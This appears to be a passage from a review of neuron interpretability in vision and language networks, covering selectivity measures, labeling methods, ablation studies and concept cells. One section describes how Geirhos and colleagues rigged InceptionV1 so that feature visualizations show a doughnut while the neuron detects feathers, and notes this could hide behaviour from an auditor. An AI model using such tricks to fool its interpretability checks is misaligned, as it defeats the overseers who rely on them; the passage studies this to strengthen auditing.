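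Concept cells can also learn new associations within a session. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment in which researchers paired something a cell already responded to with something new, for instance by editing a photograph to place a celebrity beside the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, cells began to respond to the new item on its own. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, this response was as fast as the original one in about half of the cases. That suggests that the cell's own tuning had changed, and that the new picture wasn't simply reminding the patient of the old one. CLIP's weights stay fixed during use, so it can't learn new associations without further training.

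Researchers can examine CLIP far more completely than a brain. They can record every neuron in a layer as the model processes millions of images, read each neuron's weights and switch it off. They can also see whether an image pushes a neuron's input below zero. An electrode beside a brain cell detects only spikes, so if the cell is already silent, researchers can't tell whether a picture inhibits it or has no effect.

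This makes CLIP useful for testing the sampling argument. A set of 100 pictures with several of Trump and none of Pence could make the Trump neuron look like a grandmother cell. Researchers could repeat the test on every neuron in the layer with many random sets of 100 pictures, then count how many things each apparently exclusive neuron responds to in a much larger collection. They would learn how much a short test can exaggerate selectivity in CLIP, where they can check the answer, but not how many things a human cell responds to.

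### Predicting and describing brain activity with AI models

A different line of research uses language and vision-language models to predict brain activity. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which CLIP models predicted activity in high-level visual cortex better than models trained on images alone. This method can't show that the brain and CLIP use the same kind of units.

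Such predictions usually come from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Suppose a model has one neuron for dogs, with activation d, and one for hats, with activation h, and that a brain area's response is 2d. Now replace these neurons with two mixed ones:

u = (d + h)/√2 and v = (d − h)/√2.

Since √2(u + v) = 2d, the mixed neurons predict the brain area exactly as well, even though neither is specific to dogs. Prediction accuracy depends on what information the layer contains, not on whether single neurons carry it.

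The brain data are often unsuitable for this question too. A brain scan averages over many cells, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things, so the average hides what each one responds to. A model may also match the brain data well for a simple reason. Lad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a language model's predictions of brain activity depended almost entirely on nouns, so the model and the brain may have shared little more than information about which objects were in the picture.

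Lad and colleagues studied single cells in monkeys, 438 from V1, an early visual area, and 205 from V4, a middle one. For each cell, they used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict the cell's responses, to search 1.2 million photographs for the 15 that should excite it most and the 15 that should excite it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these photographs and summarised what each set had in common. An image generator made new pictures from the summaries, and the twin predicted the cell's responses to them.

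For 96.1% of the V4 cells, pictures made from a description of what excites the cell produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs did so for only about 10% of cells. Descriptions of what suppresses a cell also worked well in V4 but worked for only 56% of the V1 cells, perhaps because simple visual patterns are hard to describe.

Short descriptions can therefore capture much of what excites these cells, or at least their twins. But the cells respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture, and are not concept cells. The test also comes closer to measuring the cell's recall than its precision, because the cell may respond to things that the description leaves out. And because the same twin was used to select the original photographs and to score the generated ones, its errors could affect both steps. Showing the generated pictures to the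 monkeys and recording from the real cells would remove that problem.

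## Can the labels given to neurons be trusted?

A label such as "monarch butterfly detector" is an inference from how strongly a neuron responded to certain images. A person or a program picks a name that seems to fit those responses, and the name can be wrong even if every recording is accurate. The images may be unrepresentative, or the chosen measure of selectivity may hide most of what the neuron does.

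### Why measures of selectivity disagree

Gale and colleagues, who described AlexNet's monarch butterfly neuron, compared several measures on the same neurons. They recorded about 5,200 neurons in AlexNet's last three hidden layers as the network processed the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly.

The strictest measure requires every image of a category to activate the neuron more than any other image does. No neuron passed, although some of the same researchers had found units like this in small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once. A looser measure is precision among the top images, the share of a neuron's 60 or 100 most activating images that come from one category. Another compares averages. If μ_A is the neuron's mean activation for category A and μ_B is its mean for all other images, its class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) is

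(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B).

In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons scored above 0.9 on CCMAS, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

| Neuron | CCMAS | Precision among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, number 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc7, number 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6, number 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| conv5, number 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50 for one of a category's 100 images and 0 for every other image in the collection. Then μ_A is 0.5, μ_B is 0 and CCMAS is 1, the maximum, although the neuron doesn't respond to 99% of the category. Now suppose the activation is 0.9 for every image in the category and 0.8 for every other image. The neuron separates the category perfectly, but CCMAS is only 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. Real neurons are closer to the first case, because most images don't activate them. One fc7 neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws,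 but the most common category among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

Measures that account for missed images give much lower estimates. Gale and colleagues calculated the share of a category's images that activated a neuron more than every image outside the category. The highest value in the network was 8%, for neuron 255 in fc7, which looks almost perfect in the table.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximises "informedness", which is recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of images outside the category that stay below the threshold. The butterfly neuron reached 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarch butterflies. This is because only 1,241 of the 721,536 images were monarchs. A recall of 94% and a specificity of 88%, for example, would give 0.82, but would put about 1,170 butterflies and 86,000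 other images above the threshold.

The same problem affects neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were in a bus category. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest overlap score for buses had no buses among its top 100 images. The two highest-scoring neurons in a VGG-16 trained on scenes had 45 and 53. The test may miss some buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a street scene with a bus in it may be labelled as something else. Even 45% is 150 times the share of buses in the collection, so that neuron's activity clearly correlates with buses, though most of its top images show other things.

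The researchers also used an image generator to produce 100 optimised pictures for each of 3,299 neurons. At least five people looked at each set and judged whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. For 59% of the output neurons, at least 80% of participants judged that they did. This fell to 4% in the last convolutional layer and 3% in fc6. Even when participants agreed on an object in those two layers, it matched the category of the neuron's most activating photograph only 34% and 23% of the time, respectively.

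These figures underestimate how many neurons have a recognisable theme, because participants had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. The crowd workers who labelled AlexNet's neurons in 2014 saw real photographs and could name any theme. They found a consistent one for about 60% of neurons.

### How top examples mislead

A clear case of misleading examples comes from a language model, Google's BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the model's final layer. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On sentences from novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a coat or a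 briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear but different label for the same neuron.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were a neuron's top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. Random directions produced patterns in 27 of 33 cases, about as often as neurons did.

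Bolukbasi and colleagues think the patterns come largely from how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together in its activation space, and each collection occupies its own region. The top sentences in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share features unrelated to that direction, and the top sentences from another collection tend to share different features. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since some annotators found them far more often than others.

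Some directions had a stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and 1.9% in all four at once. The 1.9% figure is far more than chance would produce. But lists of top sentences are a poor way to find these directions.

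It is unclear how far the result applies to images. The "neurons" in this study are entries in the list of numbers that BERT passes from block to block, which are weak candidates for concept neurons. Single neurons seemed meaningful more often than random directions in InceptionV1, but not in BERT. Even so, researchers can easily check whether a neuron's pattern holds across photographs, drawings and scenes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), another study of language models, drew its examples from a mixture of many text collections and argues that a pattern is more convincing if it holds across several of them.

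Even a varied collection of top examples leaves out a neuron's moderate activations. The label "East Africa", for instance, fits one CLIP neuron's strongest responses but not its moderate ones, which are much more common.

A lower cut-off creates a different problem, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. High activations are rare, so most images above a cut-off are only just above it. If the number of images halves with each extra unit of activation, half of those above any cut-off are within one unit of it. A small change in the cut-off can then add or remove many of the examples. Zhou and colleagues propose giving every image x a weight proportional to exp(βs(x)), where s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly to favour active images. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, a small change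 in the target activation altered the weighted selection less than it altered the selection made with a sharp cut-off.

### How a network can fool feature visualization

Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 to produce misleading visualizations. In the altered network, one neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

The trick depends on a small added classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, because a visualization starts as random noise and never looks much like a photograph. If F is the activity of the network's feather neuron, D is that of its doughnut neuron and k is a very large number, the circuit amounts to

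B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new neuron A copies the feather neuron. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A copies the doughnut neuron. Searching for an image that excites A therefore produces an image of a doughnut.

A second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that feature visualizations usually drive neurons to much higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added units to a ResNet that stay at zero for every photograph and switch on only at these extreme levels. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from an outside auditor who relied on the visualizations.

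Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary network, InceptionV1, by comparing the activity that visualizations and photographs cause in each layer. They visualized output neurons, whose categories are known. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, so in those layers the activity caused by a visualization of a cat resembled that caused by photographs of cats no more than the activity caused by photographs of aeroplanes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only output neurons, so it does not show that pictures of early neurons, such as curve detectors, are equally unrepresentative.

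The paper also proves limits on what a visualization can guarantee. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows one image that gives 1 and one that gives 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the neuron, no prediction method can guarantee anything better. For any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same two extreme images for which the predictions are off by at least 0.5. There is also no guaranteed way to tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

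Even for a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the image that maximises the sum shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Every pixel with a positive weight is at full brightness and every pixel with a negative weight is at zero, however large or small the weights are.

The theorems concern guarantees, and a method without one may still work well on the neurons that training produces. People who interpret neurons rarely rely on two images alone. Several independent kinds of evidence are much harder to fake than one, which is why the case for curve detectors rests on seven arguments. The doughnut trick would fail as soon as someone looked at the neuron's top photographs, which would show feathers, or traced its incoming weights. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods.

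They add that researchers have manipulated dataset examples too, so the combination isn't foolproof. Combining methods also helps less if they share a weakness. Top photographs and optimised images both show only what activates a neuron most strongly, so even when they agree, we don't learn what activates it moderately.

### How programs write labels

People can't inspect every neuron in a large network, so programs now write most labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list matches each image in a collection. It also records a neuron's average activation for each image, then labels the neuron with the word whose scores across the collection are most similar to those activations.

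MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes phrases instead of choosing from a list. Its training data, as *DeViL* (2023) describes them, are more than 50,000 descriptions that people wrote after seeing the active regions of a neuron's top 15 images. From these descriptions, MILAN learns the probability p(s | E) of a description s given a set of image regions E, and the probability p(s) of the description in general. It then looks for the description with the highest value of

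log p(s | E) − λ log p(s),

where λ controls the penalty for common phrases. Suppose λ is 1, "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the images and 0.05 in general, and "dogs' ears" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.001. The first is twice as likely as usual and the second 40 times, so MILAN chooses "dogs' ears". *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method's reliance on this one set of descriptions limits its use for other tasks.

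MAIA (2024) uses a model that handles both images and text to propose an explanation from the images that activate a neuron most strongly. It then tests the explanation by generating or editing images. For example, if a neuron seems to respond to dogs on lawns, MAIA can check whether the neuron still responds when the lawn is removed.

Most of these methods give each neuron one description. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises this for assuming that a single concept dominates. Some alternatives allow several concepts, such as Compositional Explanations, which produces labels like "cat OR dog", and Linear Explanations, which produces weighted sums like 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

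*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) explains a feature by activating it directly, rather than by finding images that activate it. A vision-language model is given a blank white image and asked to describe it, while the feature's direction is added to the image encoder's activations at every position. The language model then describes the image as if the feature were present. The features come from sparse autoencoders, so this is not yet a test on individual neurons.

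Steering avoids some labeling errors caused by things that often appear together. One feature's top images led to the label "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of intertwined branches with berries. The researchers examined the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most. In 125 cases in one model, the label based on top images with highlighted regions named an animal, while the label from steering described a background. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced this number to 19. The error is probably much rarer overall, because the researchers chose features on which the two methods disagreed.

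### Scoring a label by its predictions

A good label should let someone predict which new images will activate the neuron. To test this, researchers mark whether each image fits the label and compare the marks with the neuron's activations. If a_i is the activation for image i and c_i is 1 when the label fits and 0 otherwise, the correlation is the average over all images of

(a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c),

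where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for the three images of pets in a set of ten and 0 for the rest. Two of the pets are dogs, and three of the other images show animals that aren't pets. The label "pet" has a correlation of 1 with the neuron's output, "dog" has 0.76 and "animal" has 0.53. Scoring the labels on only the three active images would wrongly favour "animal" over "dog", because all three show animals but only two show dogs.

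Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels with two simple checks. One makes a correct concept too narrow by deleting half of its marks at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding marks. A reliable score should fall in both checks. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score (IoU), the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Scores based only on the top images failed, as did the difference between mean activations, the numerator of the CCMAS formula.

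Calculating a correlation from a mixture of top images and random ones also failed. A few random images rarely include near misses, such as a bear for the pet neuron, so a label that is too broad can still score well. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a similar shortcut, checking its labels against a few activating samples and random others, though it calls the result only a rough measure of confidence.

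Better scoring is expensive if people mark the images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that marking every image for a single label would cost about $600. Mistakes are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The study's raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 10 images in 1,000 showed the concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

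They reduced the cost by showing raters more of the images likely to affect the correlation, then weighting the answers to correct for this selection. They also combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Across two vision models, Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall, ahead of MAIA and another method based on language models. Its ability to describe a neuron as a mixture of concepts may have mattered more than MAIA's ability to run experiments on it.

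Ferrando and colleagues report some of the most recent label scores, using two measures. The first (AUROC) is the chance that an image generated from the label activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Guessing would give 0.5. For the second, another model outlines whatever the label names in the five test images that activate the feature most, and the score is how much the outlined area overlaps the region where the feature is active.

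| Source of the label | AUROC, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 | Overlap, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.211 | 0.220 |
| Top images with active regions highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

Using both sources gives the best AUROC, and labels based on top images tended to score higher when steering had independently produced a similar label. This supports combining methods. But even with the best labels, a random photograph has about a one in six chance of activating the feature more than a picture made from its label. The overlap is also modest, since two regions of equal size with an overlap score of 0.2 share only a third of their area.

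Both measures can also give a poor label a high score. If a feature responds to all dogs, pictures made from the label "terrier" will activate it reliably, so AUROC can be high even though the label is too narrow. The overlap can be high for a label that is too broad, such as "animal", because in a photograph of a dog the outline of the animal is the outline of the dog.

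## Do networks depend on their most selective neurons?

A network may not use a neuron even if the neuron's label is correct. Two teams tested this in 2018 by removing neurons, and their conclusions at first seem contradictory.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether removing a selective neuron does more damage than removing an unselective one. They tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

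They measured each neuron's selectivity with a class-selectivity index that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS, using the category that activates the neuron most. The index is the difference between the neuron's mean activation for that category and its mean activation for all the others, divided by the sum of the two means. Gale and colleagues' criticism of the index applies here too.

Morcos and colleagues then removed each neuron by fixing its activation at zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in error (a correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective neuron tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons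 was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading, and that such neurons might even harm performance.

However, the index measures selectivity for categories, not for concepts. Suppose a CIFAR-10 neuron has a mean activation of 1 for each of cats, dogs, deer and horses, and 0 for every other category. It could be a perfect fur detector, but its mean activation for the nine categories other than cats is 3/9, so its index is only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

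### Reliance on single neurons and memorisation

The same paper links reliance on individual neurons to memorisation. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with some labels shuffled at random. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising it, because the label has nothing to do with the picture. They removed more and more neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on correct ones.

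Their explanation is that memorising many separate facts takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a network that memorises is more likely to depend on any randomly chosen neuron.

The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Of 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with various training settings, the correlation between robustness to removal and test accuracy was 0.914. This is strong evidence that networks that generalise well depend less on any particular small set of neurons. But the neurons were removed at random, so these results don't show that memorising networks depend on selective neurons.

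### What average accuracy hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong measure of a specialised neuron's effect. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common categories, and removing one neuron lowers accuracy on only one category, by 50 percentage points. Mean accuracy falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 points, which is easy to overlook.

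They removed neurons one at a time from AlexNet and a small ResNet, and measured accuracy separately for each category. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

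The largest loss among 365 categories will look big partly by chance, so the researchers also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the neurons in the layer. This caused smaller maximum losses, which shows that the neurons were more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them.

Removing a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger maximum drop in accuracy on any single category, even though it tended to affect overall accuracy less. A simple classifier used the neurons' responses to predict which category would lose the most accuracy. On networks it had not been trained on, it was right about 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

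Zhou and colleagues regard their results as compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, and this is convincing for ImageNet. Averaging accuracy across categories is a weaker explanation for the networks with only ten categories, where a loss of 50 points on one category would lower mean accuracy by 5 points unless other categories improved. Most neurons in those networks may have had close substitutes.

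### Training networks to be less selective

To test whether networks need to develop selective neurons in the first place, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training itself. A network normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its classification errors. They trained networks to reduce

classification loss − α × mean selectivity,

where mean selectivity is the average class-selectivity index, first within each convolutional layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer was exempt, because its neurons have to be selective for categories.

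Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm. The table compares networks trained with the penalty to networks of the same design trained without it. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no significant change |
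| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a strong one cut it from about 52% to about 25%. Most neurons still responded to at least 80% of images after accuracy had begun to fall, so silent neurons alone do not explain the drop.

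A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved the same selectivity into them. But in the last two convolutional layers, the most selective combinations were about as selective with a strong penalty as without one. Neurons that match objects are most common in those layers, so the networks may still have had combinations there that represented particular categories.

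The experiment is good evidence that a network can classify images well without neurons that are highly selective for categories. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons. A network trained with the penalty learns another way to do the task, while the later layers of an ordinary network have already learned to use its existing neurons. The bed neuron was therefore useful to AlexNet, even if a different AlexNet could have classified images well without one. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only convolutional classifiers, and their penalty applied to selectivity for categories, so a network could have kept neurons for fur or wheels.

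### How few neurons a category needs

Removing several neurons together shows more clearly how much a network depends on them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports such a test on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes. The researchers ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. They ranked the neurons using training images and measured the effect of removing them on different images, so that neurons ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result.

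The four most important neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Guessing would give 50% on this test.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could barely recognise ski resorts without those 20 neurons, and it needed little else in the layer to recognise them. The other scenes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 neurons most important to a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

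Neurons important to many scenes matched nameable concepts better than neurons important to one scene or none. This makes sense if the network reuses these neurons, since snow is evidence for several kinds of scene. It also suggests that a neuron that is selective for a concept can be useful without being selective for a category. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture in other networks, where some neurons mattered to most categories, some to specific ones and some to none.

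These experiments show that a small group of neurons can be essential, but a group of 20 is far from a local code with one neuron per scene. The researchers also chose the neurons by their effect, not their selectivity. They found that the most important neurons had sensible labels, but this doesn't mean that every neuron with a clear label is important.

### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

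Image generators allow a more direct test, because changing a neuron can change what appears in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. A GAN is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. A "tree neuron" in a GAN is active where a tree will later appear, rather than detecting a tree in an existing picture.

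To find out whether such neurons cause trees, the researchers forced a set of them on, then off, and compared the results. For a set of neurons U and an object c, the average causal effect is

(share of pixels showing c with U on) − (share with U off),

divided by the share of pixels that normally show c. If trees cover 30% of pixels with the neurons on, 5% with them off and 20% normally, the effect is 25/20, or 1.25. The researchers found that objects usually depended on several neurons, so they searched for sets with a large combined effect.

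In a GAN that draws churches, switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, averaged over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed in place, and the GAN filled in walls and windows that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, and the doors suited each building in size and style. Later layers evidently combine the door neurons' activity with information about the surroundings.

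In a GAN that draws conference rooms, switching off 20 neurons removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but the same treatment only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN learned that conference rooms always have chairs. Another possibility is that more than 20 neurons can produce a chair. A kitchen GAN often drew large windows while its best window neuron was inactive, which is some evidence that other neurons can substitute.

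The researchers also looked for neurons that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Switching off 20 of these made the pictures more realistic, and people preferred the altered version 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random neurons made no difference (49.9%). These results are hard to explain if the neurons merely correlate with what appears in the picture.

### When other neurons make up for a loss

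If removing a neuron has no effect, the network may not use it, or another neuron may provide the same signal. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 when a picture shows snow, and the network answers "ski resort" if A + B is above 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing both leaves 0, and the answer changes. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them to answer "ski resort".

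Training can encourage this kind of redundancy. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which can lead a network to store the same information in several places. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained this way tolerated the removal of about as many neurons as dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels deteriorated quickly. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, single neurons there became less important to particular categories, while neurons in the preceding layer became more important.

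Removing a neuron can also change how other neurons behave. If A normally inhibits a third neuron, C, then C may become active when A is gone and pass on similar information. The network then still gives the same answer, even though C was not a working backup before the removal.

Removing neurons in groups can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single neurons confirmed the weak link between selectivity and damage, but removing many neurons suggested that selectivity was beneficial. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a neuron at its average activation did more harm than fixing it at zero, perhaps because zero is a common activation in networks that use ReLU.

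### Tracing a neuron's effect in CLIP

Compensation is a particular problem in the vision transformer versions of CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that removing neurons understated their role, and that the neurons' direct contributions to the final image vector were negligible. They therefore measured what each neuron contributes through later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

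Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ aₕᵢ vₕ,

where pᵢ is the neuron's activation at image patch i, aₕᵢ is how much attention head h pays to that patch, and vₕ is a fixed vector for that neuron and head, as in the decomposition of CLIP's convolutional versions.

The researchers compared two ways of removing a layer's influence in a 12-layer model. When they replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 with averages and let the rest of the network respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they replaced only the second-order effects in the final vector, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the difference to "self-repair", in which later parts of the network make up for the loss.

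The lower figure measures how much the network's usual output depends on these neurons, while the higher one measures how well the network performs without them. The two can differ because the network can rely heavily on a layer and still have a partial substitute for it.

Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Keeping the effect only where it was large and using an average elsewhere hardly changed accuracy. But a neuron that rarely has a large effect may still respond to several things. One neuron had large effects on pictures of both yachts and cars, and its closest matches among common English words included "yacht" and "cabriolet".

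Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to fool CLIP. They took the 100 neurons that best separated dogs from deer and listed other words associated with those neurons. A language model then described scenes that combined a dog with some of the words, and an image generator drew them. On average, CLIP mistook the dog for a deer in 22.7 of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, the attack succeeded in 5.3 to 8.0 pictures in 100, still well above the rates for random neurons. The added objects change many neurons at once, as the words in a typographic attack do, so the test is stronger evidence for the descriptions of the group than for the role of any one neuron.

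## Why do many neurons respond to unrelated things?

Training improves a network's answers, and those answers can be equally good whether one neuron or many represent a concept. This makes InceptionV1's neuron that responds to both cats and cars less surprising than its neurons that respond to curves. We need to ask why a concept would ever line up with a single neuron before we ask why some neurons respond to several concepts.

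### Are neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random directions, each a mixture of all the neurons in a layer. In AlexNet and in networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that scored highest along random directions. The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as the images for a neuron did, although the researchers judged this by eye.

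Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with Network Dissection's overlap score. If most directions are meaningful, replacing the neurons with random directions should leave the number of detected concepts about the same, but the number should fall if training lines concepts up with neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. This turns each neuron into a mixture of all 256 but keeps every length and angle. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller falls.

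The next layer can reverse the rotation and give exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer by retraining the later layers of an AlexNet whose accuracy was 50.3%. Accuracy rose to 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original one. Lining up concepts with neurons therefore made the layer easier for people to read but barely affected accuracy.

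The two studies disagree largely because they used different methods. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, while Network Dissection compares the image regions where a neuron is active with labels across a whole collection. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a random combination of neurons consistently showed heads, but the combination matched heads less well across the whole collection than a single neuron did. Consistent top examples are weak evidence of a meaningful direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues also found in BERT.

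The rotation test is the better evidence that neurons are special in this layer. But it compares neurons only with random directions, so a carefully chosen combination of neurons could still match a concept better than any single neuron does.

### Why a nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special

If a layer only multiplied and added, no set of axes would be special. Rotating its activations and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would leave the network's output unchanged, but the layer's neurons would respond to different things.

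A function like ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the order of rotation and ReLU matters, rotating the neurons' inputs would produce a different network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the neuron axes in such a layer a privileged basis.

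This favors features that align with individual neurons. If fur has its own neuron, the network can cut off faint evidence of fur without affecting anything else. If fur is spread across ten neurons, each neuron's cut-off also applies to whatever else that neuron represents. But other pressures can outweigh this advantage.

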